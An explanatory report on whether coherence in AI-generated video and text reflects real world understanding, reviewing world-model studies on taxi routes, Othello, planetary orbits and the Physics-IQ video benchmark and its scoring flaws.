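# Does long-horizon coherence in generated media measure general world understanding?

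## The claim that coherent output shows understanding, and how to test it

Generative AI systems now produce minutes of video, game worlds that a player can walk through, and stories of many thousands of words. Coherence is how well the later parts of such a sequence agree with the earlier parts, and the horizon is the sequence's length in seconds, steps or words. Some researchers take coherence over a long horizon as a sign that the system understands how the world works and could use that understanding to reason and plan. Others think good-looking output is far too little evidence for that conclusion.

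*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), illustrates a failure of coherence with an imaginary player who walks through a generated castle, turns a corner, comes back, and finds an extra tower where there was empty sky. Viewers of the demonstration footage for Genie 4, Google's generator of explorable worlds, reported a similar error, in which a castle tower went from square to round within about eleven seconds. How the system produces its images has a good deal to do with whether two natural inferences hold: that such errors show it has no grasp of what a castle is, and that their absence would show it has one.

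### How a model produces a long text or video

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A long story takes tens of thousands of these steps. Unless someone adds a planning stage, there is no written outline that later chapters have to match.

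Most video generators work by diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to real clips and the network learns to remove it. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a video remains. Bill Peebles, who led the team behind OpenAI's video generator Sora, described the procedure in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. Sora divides the clip into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a short stretch of time, and every block exchanges information with every other block throughout. Because Sora generates the whole clip at once, the end is unlikely to become inconsistent with the beginning.

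That only works up to a fixed length. To go further, or to let a player choose where to walk, the system has to build on its own output. It generates a chunk of frames, takes the recent ones back in together with the player's next command, and generates the next chunk. MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* compares this with the way a language model keeps adding words. In the notation of a recent survey, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, treat each step as a draw from

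*p*(next frame | history, action, other conditions)

where the history holds the earlier frames and commands, and the other conditions might be a text prompt or a reference picture.

The extra tower can enter at several points. A conventional game engine stores the castle as an entry with a position and a number of towers, and redraws it from that entry whenever the player looks. A typical video generator has no such entry. Wang, Chen and colleagues explain in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) that in most large video models, the "state" of the world is the sequence of frames so far, or the last few of them. Once the castle is no longer in those frames, the model has to make it up again from what castles usually look like, and may give it three towers instead of two. Starling Lab (2026) notes that Genie 3, an earlier version, never generates places that the player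 doesn't look at.

Frames that are still in the model's input can also cause errors. If one chunk shows a smudge on the skyline, the model may turn it into a turret in the next chunk, which then becomes input for the following one. Engineers call this gradual loss of consistency "drift." Long texts have similar weaknesses. A heroine's brown eyes may turn blue two hundred pages later because the early chapter no longer fits in the model's input, or because it fits but the model gives that line very little weight.

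### Staying the same and changing correctly

The tower is a failure of temporal consistency, which requires objects, places, people and stated facts to stay the same over a sequence unless something changes them. Causal consistency requires changes to have the right causes, and causes to have the right effects. If a candle burns all night in a generated room and still stands at full height in the morning, the scene is causally inconsistent, but a simple check for sameness would find no error.

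Liu and colleagues point out that many generated worlds evolve only within the viewer's field of view, so a candle stops burning when nobody is looking at it. *WorldMemBench* (2026) tests models by moving the camera away from a place and later returning to it. It scores how well a model retains static content separately from how well it continues events out of sight. Models that retained static content well did not always continue the events correctly.

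A generated scene can be plausible without being consistent with earlier frames. A castle with three towers is plausible even if it had a different number a minute earlier. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026) makes this point about revisited scenes in general. A judge therefore has to compare the two views, because looking at frames one by one will miss the error.

### What "world model" and "understanding" mean

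The two sides of the debate often mean different things by "world model". *From language models to world models*, an explainer from CNIL, the French data protection authority, records a split between "understanding the world" and "predicting the future".

The older meaning is something inside a head. Liu and colleagues trace it to Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist of the mid-twentieth century, who proposed that the mind carries a model which mirrors the structure of the outside world and lets its owner work out what would happen if. Control engineers turned the idea into equations, with a state *S*, an action *A* and a rule *f* that gives the next state:

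*S*(t+1) = *f*(*S*(t), *A*(t))

The computer scientist Yann LeCun uses "world model" in this sense. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he summarizes it as "state, action, next state". An implicit world model is a representation of this sort that forms inside a network during training, without anyone having built it in.

In its newer sense, "world model" refers to a product that takes actions or camera moves as input and generates video of what the viewer would see next. The precise term is "video world model", and it doesn't imply that the product understands the world. Genie 4 is a world model in this sense by definition, but whether the network inside it models the world is an open question.

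The open question is hard to answer by inspection because the systems rarely let users read their internal state. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, reviewed 163 papers that built world models and found only 6 with an interface that lets a user ask, while the system runs, what objects exist or what their physical properties are. Without a state to read, people judge the systems by their pictures. I suspect no one planned this, but it explains much of why people give coherence so much weight.

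To make world understanding testable, this report defines it as knowledge of how the world works that a system can use on tasks other than the one it was trained on. For example, a system that understands falling should be able to help a robot catch a dropped cup as well as draw the cup falling. The definition does not cover consciousness.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim took its current form in February 2024, when OpenAI published *Video generation models as world simulators*, its technical report on Sora, a model that could generate up to a minute of high-definition video. Under the heading "Long-range coherence and object permanence", OpenAI reported that Sora could often, though not always, keep people, animals and objects intact while they were hidden or out of frame. Some changes could also persist, such as a painter's new strokes on a canvas or the bite marks a man left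 in a burger. Sora had no built-in notion of objects or three-dimensional space. OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale" and concluded that making video models larger was a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. On its product page, OpenAI went further and presented Sora as a foundation for models that can "understand and simulate the real world", which it expected to be an important milestone towards artificial general intelligence.

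The evidence for these claims was a set of sample clips. OpenAI described its evaluation as qualitative and published no scores. It also acknowledged failures, such as glass shattering wrongly, food not always changing when eaten, and objects appearing from nowhere. The report documents a large improvement in coherence. Inferring understanding from that improvement is a further step, and the inference has a weaker and a stronger form.

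The strong form of the claim is that coherence *requires* understanding, so no system can keep a long sequence coherent unless it knows how the depicted world works. The weak form is only that coherence *correlates* with understanding across systems, so the more coherent of two systems usually understands more. A single system that stays coherent without understanding disproves the strong form. The weak form can still hold despite a few such systems, but establishing it requires many systems and a separate measure of understanding for each.

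### Why prediction might force a model to learn causes

The main argument for the strong form is older than Sora and was originally about language models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that to predict the next token well enough, a system has to understand the reality that produced it. Peebles applies the same reasoning to video in the Sequoia Capital interview, arguing that to solve the prediction task, "you need to develop an internal representation of how the world functions".

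The argument is roughly that training rewards a model for small prediction errors, and possible scenes are too varied for a model to reduce its error by storing examples. But scenes share a much smaller set of causes, such as solid objects, gravity and people with intentions. A model that represents those causes can predict a huge number of scenes efficiently, so enough training on enough data should push it towards representing them. Coherence should then follow without separate training, because a model that represents a tower as a solid object is unlikely to duplicate it.

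Peebles gives the example of asking Sora 2 for a basketball player taking a free throw. If the player misses, the ball rebounds off the backboard, whereas earlier models would have bent its path into the hoop to match the prompt. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, made a similar case in 2025 for Google's video model Veo 3. According to The Decoder, a news site, he was struck by how well it models intuitive physics, and he believes such systems capture "some of the real structure of the physical world".

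The weak step is inferring that the model represents causes because doing so would be efficient. Training rewards low error on footage like the training data, and it doesn't penalise shortcuts that achieve this. Wang and colleagues, in *From Generation to Simulation*, think today's world models rely on such shortcuts, sampling from the visual patterns of their training data rather than solving for the underlying physics.

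Peebles's explanation of object permanence is also compatible with a shortcut. He says object permanence arises because every block of the clip has access to every other block. A network with that access can copy the dog from an earlier block into a later one, and it isn't obvious that this requires any knowledge of dogs. But he also says that it began to appear only once training compute passed a critical level, so the access alone can't have been sufficient.

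### The objection that pixels are the wrong thing to predict

LeCun, then at Meta, rejected the simulator thesis soon after Sora's debut. He wrote that modelling the world for action by generating pixels was "wasteful and doomed to failure", as The Decoder reported in *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*. He argued that a model can give every possible next word a probability because text has a finite vocabulary, but nobody knows how to write down a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames of a video. Most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact flutter of each leaf, doesn't follow from the frames before it, so a model that must draw that detail has to make it up.

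On this view, planning needs a model that discards such details and predicts in a more abstract description of the scene. LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which trains one network to produce the description and another to predict how it will change. LeCun (2026) maintained his position in *World Models*, an April lecture at Brown University, where he listed "world simulators" and "video generation systems" among the things that world models should not be. He defines a world model as one that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome.

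LeCun still says in his slides that token-based generative models "simply do not work" on data such as video. As a claim about how the output looks, this is hard to reconcile with the generators of 2026. A diffusion model can draw a sample without having to write down the distribution over frames. The separate claim about planning holds up better, because good-looking video can't settle it. Testing that claim requires planning with a video model and checking whether the plans work.

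LeCun can also cite his own work on V-JEPA, a video model of the type he prefers. The Decoder reported in *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right* that V-JEPA learned some basic physics from watching video, without generating any pixels. If that is right, a system can have some understanding without producing coherent output, but this doesn't show that generators lack understanding. Peebles, Hassabis and LeCun all had a stake in the answer. Peebles and Hassabis led groups that make video generators, and LeCun chairs AMI Labs, a company built around the alternative.

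### Four tests

Psychologists have long faced this type of problem. They cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they give people questionnaires and then have to check whether each one measures the property its makers say it measures. The degree to which it does is its construct validity. People who read a coherence score as a measure of understanding have to check its construct validity too, and four questions can help them do so.

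One way to test the claim is to check whether systems that produce more coherent output also score higher on other measures of understanding. The usual tool is a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores move together. A coefficient near 1 means that systems with high scores on one measure also have high scores on the other, while one near −1 means they have low scores on the other. If the coefficient is near 0, knowing one score hardly helps to guess the other.

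The weak form of the claim depends on this correlation, which is easy to misread in two ways. First, it may be computed from only a handful of systems. *WorldMemBench* compares nine models, a respectable number for the field, but with nine systems and no real relationship, chance alone produces a coefficient above 0.67 or below −0.67 about one time in twenty. Second, larger and newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, so two abilities can rise together because both improve with the training budget. Comparing systems of similar size, or two versions of the same system, gives stronger evidence.

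A test should check whether ratings of coherence measure something distinct from visual or stylistic quality. A sharp, well-lit castle looks more solid than a blurry one to human viewers, and possibly also to judge models, the AI systems that many researchers use to score generated output. Fluent prose could likewise make a story seem more coherent than it is. If ratings of coherence mostly follow polish, they add little to a rating of polish. They would also be a poor measure of understanding, since *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) found physical understanding to be unrelated to visual realism across a range of video models.

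One test of understanding is whether a model's output stays coherent when the situation changes. Suppose one model has learned how things fall and another has absorbed many clips of things falling. Both will produce the same video of an ordinary ball in an ordinary room. Their videos will differ when the tester alters the gravity, swaps in an unfamiliar object, or combines two familiar causes in a way the training footage never did. This is the most direct test of the idea that prediction forces a model to learn causes. It is hard to run on commercial systems because the tester has to know that the situation is new to the model, and developers seldom publish what they trained on. OpenAI's Sora report, for example, leaves out the implementation details.

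Coherence can come from stored records rather than understanding. On a film set, a script supervisor takes photographs and notes so that a half-eaten burger is still half-eaten in the next take, and much of the consistency comes from the photographs. A scaffold can do the same for a model. It is software around the model, such as an outline, a set of notes or a store of earlier frames, that carries information the model would otherwise have to keep itself. In *Addressable Memory for Video World Models*, a small game world model with an added memory could rebuild a scene after a detour, while a version that relied on a sliding window of recent frames could not. The added memory is useful, but the improvement is not evidence that the model learned more about scenes.

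Models can also appear coherent in even simpler ways. In the *MemoBench* (2026) tests, models with no camera control got inflated consistency scores by producing video that barely moved. The prompt can also help. Wang and colleagues note in their mechanistic survey that when an apple falls in a generated video, it can be unclear whether the model worked out that it should fall or the prompt specified it. This is hard to determine for Sora because OpenAI used a GPT language model to expand short user prompts into long, detailed captions before the video model started, so some of what makes sense in a Sora clip may come from the language model.

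The same caution applies to incoherence. Popular AI notes that the errors in the Genie 4 footage don't prove that the system lacks an internal representation of space. A person with severe amnesia may know what a castle is and still be unable to say how many towers they saw on one a minute ago. A video model could be in a similar position once the castle is no longer in its context window, and its low score would then mostly reflect its memory.

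## Taxi routes and planetary orbits predicted without the right map or law

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used taxi routes in Manhattan to test whether a model had learned the right map. A city has a fixed number of intersections, each with a short list of legal turns, so a researcher can check a generated route turn by turn and work out what a model with the right map would do in any situation. It is harder to say how much a video model has learned about castles, because nobody can write down everything there is to know about them. A taxi route is a very simple generated sequence, but it has to be coherent in the same sense as a video, with each turn fitting where the earlier turns led.

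### Training a model on taxi rides

The pickup and drop-off points came from New York's public taxi records. The researchers built three sets of routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. "Shortest paths" took the quickest way. "Noisy shortest paths" took the quickest way after the researchers randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic. "Random walks" followed streets chosen at random.

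Each training example was a line of text with the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. For each version, the team trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in the line without giving it the map.

The models did very well on the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of points were valid, and the shortest-paths model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity, identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

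Legal turns can be weak evidence, though, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect Four. The board has 1,000 rows, and play goes on until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

### Testing the map from outside

The team's own tests use longer continuations. In a simple example, a town has four intersections at the corners of a square block: A in the northwest, B in the northeast, C in the southwest and D in the southeast. Two-way streets run along the four sides, and no street crosses the middle. The taxi's state is its current intersection plus its destination, which stays fixed in this example. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%.

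Compression means treating two routes alike when they lead to the same state. A taxi can get from A to D by going east and then south, or south and then east, and it can go to the same places next either way. Suppose the model correctly accepts "north" and "west" after either route. After the first route it also accepts "north, west", which leads through B back to A, but after the second it gives that last "west" a probability of only 0.1%. Because of this mismatch, the pair of routes scores 0. A pair without any mismatch scores 1, and the compression score is the average over many pairs. In Manhattan, the researchers sampled 30 continuations per pair, and a single mismatch gave the pair a 0.

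Distinction means telling different states apart. From A the taxi can go east or south, and from D it can go north or west, so "east" and "south" are the two shortest continuations that are legal at A and illegal at D. Suppose the model accepts "south", "southeast" and "southwest" at A, and "north" and "west" at D. Recall is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces. The model reproduces "south" but not "east", so recall is 1/2. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are true. Only "south" is true among the model's three, so precision is 1/3.

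A model with the right map would score 1.00 on all three measures. The table gives the Manhattan scores and the results of a detour test, in which the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones and checked whether it still completed a valid route.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
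|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-paths model almost never failed when it chose every turn, but its performance collapsed when one turn in ten was chosen for it. A driver who knew the streets would find another way. This result is close to a counterexample to the strong claim that coherence requires understanding, since the model produced long, valid and even optimal routes without a map it could use off its usual paths.

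The random-walks model distinguished different places almost perfectly and handled most detours, but it failed the compression test for half of the states. When the researchers compared only the next turn after each pair of routes, it scored 100% on compression, so all its failures involved later turns.

The team also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever a route was legal. Where the model made an impossible turn, the algorithm added a new street, placed to make sense of as many later turns as possible. The resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the team put random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate, and the map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random. It remains unclear whether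 the model had the wrong map or had a good one but kept losing track of its position.

### Looking inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reexamined the random-walks model and found a good map in it. They identified a pattern of internal activity for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these patterns gave the taxi's location correctly at least 90% of the time.

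A network can encode information without using it, so the researchers tested whether changing the taxi's encoded position changed the model's output. In 200 test scenes, they replaced that position with another intersection one turn from the destination. The model then chose the correct turn from the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead. The model also encoded the streets, though less cleanly. After the researchers inserted an intersection and fed in a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of the streets they tested.

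The failures came mostly from the model losing track of its position. Its internal patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of the neural network and overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the true position. The risk was greatest late in a ride when the destination was still far away, a situation that made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test rides.

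Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the model's encoded position was correct after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When they moved the destination further away, which lengthened the continuations, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the encoded position at the start of the continuation was still almost always right. So the score partly measures drift over a long ride, and the model's failures come more from losing the correct position along the way than from failing to encode it in the first place.

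I don't think this fully rescues it. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every turn, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691 and success in their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. That closes about a third of the gap to a perfect compression score and a quarter of the gap on detours. The shortest-paths models also look as poor internally as they do in their outputs. With the same reading method, only 13% of intersections reached the 90% mark in the shortest-paths model, and 17% in the noisy version.

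### Does wider training data fix it?

The taxi results suggest that a model learns more of the map when its training data covers more of it. Random walks include turns that a shortest path never takes. They were also the largest training set, with 91 million routes against 2.9 million shortest paths, so either variety or quantity could explain the better map. But training on 31 million noisy shortest paths produced no better a map than training on the plain ones, which points to variety.

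Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, a two-player game played with discs on an 8-by-8 board. They tested two models that Kenneth Li and colleagues built, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both did well on next-move and probe tests. The synthetic-game model scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, so it had essentially recovered the state of the board. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall. When the researchers forced random legal moves on 10% of turns, the synthetic-game model still completed 97% of its games legally, while the championship model completed 5%.

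This is probably because champions avoid bad moves, so their games contain little evidence about whether an unplayed move is illegal or just bad, or about what the board looks like after a bad move. The model can reproduce expert play without learning much about the rest of the game. Video models may have the same problem, because people mostly film ordinary events.

Later work on the taxi data supports the emphasis on coverage. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the random walks for six passes through the data, compared with one in the original study. An ordinary model reached 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of routes with 75% detours. Adding NextLat, an objective that trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. Changing the objective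 seems to help little, however, when the training routes lack variety. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, used the shortest-paths data to train a network to predict several turns ahead and keep its internal states in line with the real route. Compression rose only from 0.108 to 0.143, and success with 1% detours from 69% to 73%.

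The evidence from chess is more mixed. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and tested them against a program that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. Every model could be made to play an illegal move. The strongest attack succeeded in 97% of games against a standard model trained on 10 million random games. Against an opponent that moved at random, that model played an illegal move in 67% of games, while a model trained on 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish did so in only 15%. In this comparison the wider data gave the worse result, perhaps partly because a competent player beats a random opponent quickly and has fewer chances to play an illegal move.

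Balogh and Jelasity also criticise the 1% threshold in the compression and distinction tests as arbitrary. It could unfairly penalise a model trained on expert games, because such a model may give a legal but terrible move a probability just below 1%. However, the detour test doesn't depend on the threshold, and the championship Othello model failed that test too.

### From orbits to forces

Physical laws are more interesting than maps for the argument about prediction, because a map lists places and connections, while a short formula can explain a huge number of observations. Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*,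 tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also gets from there to the law that explains them.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer on the positions of the planets at regular intervals. Even 100 steps ahead, the model's average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved. The model would get a nearly perfect score on a coherence test.

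To find out what it had learned, the researchers developed the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some explanations over others when the data allow many. The probe works as follows:

1. Invent a new task whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, which for an orbit means the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, on a small number of examples of this task.
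3. Record its answers for cases it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat with many such tasks, and check whether the model gives related answers to cases with similar states and unrelated answers to cases with different ones.

If the transformer organises orbits by their physical state, a few examples should be enough for it to generalise sensibly on the new task. The researchers ran 100 such tasks and compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple program given the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

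They then tried the quantity at the centre of Newton's theory. They fine-tuned the model on the orbits of our own solar system, with the true gravitational force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted forces. Newton's law is

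*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

in which the distance doesn't appear at all. A search of this kind will return some formula for almost any numbers, so the strangeness of this one means little. It is more telling that five samples gave five different formulas, while the oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

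The comparison with the oracle slightly favors the critics. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so no model could infer the full force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary. But the oracle was still given the masses and distances. Its success shows that the examples were enough for a learner that already had the right variables, whereas the transformer had to find them in strings of coordinates.

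The researchers also gave a small version of the task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of 2025. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the rest. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Any of these models could have recited Newton's law, so a poor result can also mean that a system has the relevant knowledge but doesn't recognise where it applies, which is still a real weakness.

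### What the orbit model was missing

Sometimes more than one law fits the observations. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object that circles a fixed centre at a distance of 1. Gravity, which weakens with distance, and a spring-like force, which grows with distance, predict exactly the same circle at the same speed, so even a perfect, endless recording wouldn't be enough to distinguish them. Starting the object from rest at a distance of 2 would distinguish them, because it would accelerate inward at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring-like force.

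This is a sound objection to the idea that enough prediction must reveal the causes, but it doesn't explain why the orbit model failed. The model's training data included ellipses of many shapes. Gravity puts the sun at one focus of the ellipse, while a spring-like force would put it at the centre, so the data were enough to rule out a spring-like force.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) blames the design of the model instead. The original team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so at the start of training two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two random words. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model represented only roughly which positions were close together, and a model can't learn the law of gravity without distances. They trained new models on continuous coordinates, with some noise added so that the models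 would learn to correct small errors.

What these models learned depended on how many past positions they received. With the last 100 positions as input, a simple readout recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, it recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The first model is closer to Kepler and the second to Newton. The Keplerian model predicted better because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise.

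That result is a problem for the argument that better prediction pushes a model towards representing causes. On this task, the researchers had to give the model less information to make it represent forces, and its predictions got worse. The experiment was easier than the original in one respect, since every orbit had the same central mass and the force depended only on position. It also relied on readouts, so nobody yet knows whether the two-position model would pass the fine-tuning test.

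The Keplerian model is correct but partial, and it suffices for its task. The 2025 study found something similar in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to output the whole board, the predicted boards often had errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The models had recovered "enough of" the board to keep playing. Because a model can play a coherent game with only that much, a test of coherence can't detect which parts of the board it has failed to recover.

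A partial model can still be useful for other tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the Othello transformer to predict which player had more discs on the board, a task that predicting legal moves does not require. It was right 96% of the time, against 75% for an identical network without the earlier Othello training. By this report's definition, that counts as some understanding of the game, even though the transformer did poorly on the inductive bias probe.

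## Whether realistic videos match filmed physics experiments

The taxi and orbit studies checked models against a true map and a true law. For ordinary video, researchers can film a real event and check whether a model predicts what happens. Motamed's team, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a benchmark called Physics-IQ this way to test whether video models learn physics from watching videos or only learn to make videos look realistic.

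### Filming the experiments

*GEOPHYS* (2026) reports 66 short experiments, such as tipping over a row of dominoes, dropping a kettlebell on a pillow and pouring red liquid over a rubber duck. Of these, 38 involve solid objects, 15 fluids, 8 optics, 3 heat and 2 magnetism. Three fixed cameras filmed two runs of each experiment, producing 396 videos of 8 seconds each.

A model receives the first 3 seconds of a filmed experiment, or only the last frame of that clip if it works from a still image, and has to generate the next 5 seconds. Most models also receive a written description that doesn't reveal the outcome. In one experiment, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, and the model takes over when the first domino has tipped but hasn't yet touched the second. In the real film the duck stops the chain, but a model that has only seen many clips of falling dominoes may well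 knock down the whole row.

### Scoring a continuation

Because the cameras don't move, a simple program can find movement by looking for pixels that change from one frame to the next. It then compares the real and generated movement using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where both videos show movement divided by the area where at least one does. If the real and generated balls each cross 100 pixels and their paths share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or 1/3.

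Physics-IQ uses three versions of this measure, which compare where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. It also compares pixel colours directly using mean squared error, which catches mistakes such as a ball changing colour.

Even a perfect predictor wouldn't match the film exactly, because small differences in friction or timing change the result each time. The second take shows how much. The team scored it against the first as if a model had generated it, and set the result at 100. On location alone, the two takes had an average IoU of only 0.678. The full score, before multiplying by 100, is

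score = ⅓ (*S*/*S*₂ + *T*/*T*₂ + *W*/*W*₂) − (*E* − *E*₂)

where *S*, *T* and *W* are the model's three IoU values, *E* is its pixel error, and the subscript 2 marks the same quantities for the second take.

### Scores and visual realism

The team measured realism separately. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts video input, a real and a generated clip of the same scene and asked it to pick the generated one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so accuracy near 50% means the generated clips were convincing.

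| Model | Input | Physics-IQ score | Generated clips Gemini identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere | several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | one frame | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| VideoPoet | one frame | 20.3 | 85.4% |
| Lumiere | one frame | 19.0 | 79.8% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | one frame | 14.8 | 81.3% |
| Pika 1.0 | one frame | 13.0 | 80.5% |
| Sora | one frame | 10.0 | 55.6% |

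Sora was by far the most convincing and had the lowest physics score. Across the eight entries, the correlation between realism and physics was −0.46, so the more realistic entries tended to score lower on physics. With only eight entries, though, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in four (*p* = 0.249), and the 95% confidence interval is about −0.88 to 0.36.

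The coefficient is also negative only because Sora is included. Without Sora, it is about +0.21. Motamed's team concluded that physical understanding is unrelated to realism, but these results don't establish that. The results do show that a very realistic model can do badly on this test.

Sora scored badly partly because it often cut to a new shot when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, which has little to do with physics. A program that detects movement from changing pixels counts a cut as movement across the whole frame. The team expected a version that followed this instruction to score much higher.

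Participants' choices broadly agreed with the scores. When they chose the more physically plausible of two generated videos, they preferred the model with the higher score in three of four pairings. They chose VideoPoet over Sora in 19 of 25 scenes. When they compared generated videos with real ones, they never preferred the generated video for six of the eight entries.

### Problems with the reference film

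Flaws in the filmed experiments make the comparison less reliable. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) checked the 198 reference videos, with advice from two of the benchmark's original authors, and found movement unrelated to the experiment in 59 of them. Some show the grabber that releases a falling object, for example, and a model loses points if it doesn't predict how the grabber moves afterwards.

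The prompts for 69 videos, some of them also in the previous group, were unclear or incorrect. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't give the ball's speed, so a generated video in which the ball stops short of the duck isn't clearly physically wrong.

Rädsch and colleagues froze the irrelevant parts of the films, rewrote the prompts and changed the formula so that every video counts equally. They then tested six newer models under the old and new rules. The new rules reversed the order of four of the fifteen pairs of models. Wan 2.2, an open model, fell from first to third, partly because it had benefited from the irrelevant movement.

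A model's score can change a lot for reasons other than physics. With the original prompts and scoring, Sora 2's score fell from 42.8 in October 2025 to 13.5 in December and 12.7 the following April. Prompts that described the fixed camera more carefully raised the April score to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement.

Each film also records only one of several possible outcomes, and cleaning the films doesn't solve this problem. *What One Sample Cannot See* (Li and Wang, 2026) shows that scoring against a single outcome can reward a model for generating no movement. Suppose something moves in a given frame of the real film with probability *p*. Physics-IQ gives full marks when the real and generated frames are both still, so a model that never shows movement scores 1 − *p* on average. A model that shows movement scores nothing if the real scene is still, and only partial credit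 if the real scene moves, because the paths won't overlap perfectly. With a typical overlap of 0.3, it scores 0.3*p* on average. The model that never shows movement therefore scores higher unless *p* is above 1/1.3, or about 77%.

Real models can score higher when their videos are more alike. Diffusion models normally remove noise in dozens of steps. When Li and Wang cut CogVideoX from 50 steps to 2, its score rose from 30.1 to 35.6, although moving objects in two-step videos tend to blur and stop too early. Their alternative score takes two generated videos per scene, averages their errors, and subtracts half the difference between the videos, so making all the videos alike no longer improves a model's score. All five models they tested did worse on this score with two steps.

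Li and Wang also point out that the two "takes" are the same file in 14 of the 66 centre-camera pairs. The ceiling is too strict for those scenes, since no real repetition would match perfectly.

These flaws make small differences between models hard to trust, but they don't explain most of the gap to 100. The second take is itself only one possible outcome, so a model that correctly predicted the full range of outcomes would score about as well as the second take.

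### Where current models stand

Scores have risen a lot since the first eight entries. Rädsch and colleagues put the record on the original benchmark at 62.6 in June 2026. The record-holding method used V-JEPA 2, the successor to the V-JEPA model that LeCun favours, to steer a video generator.

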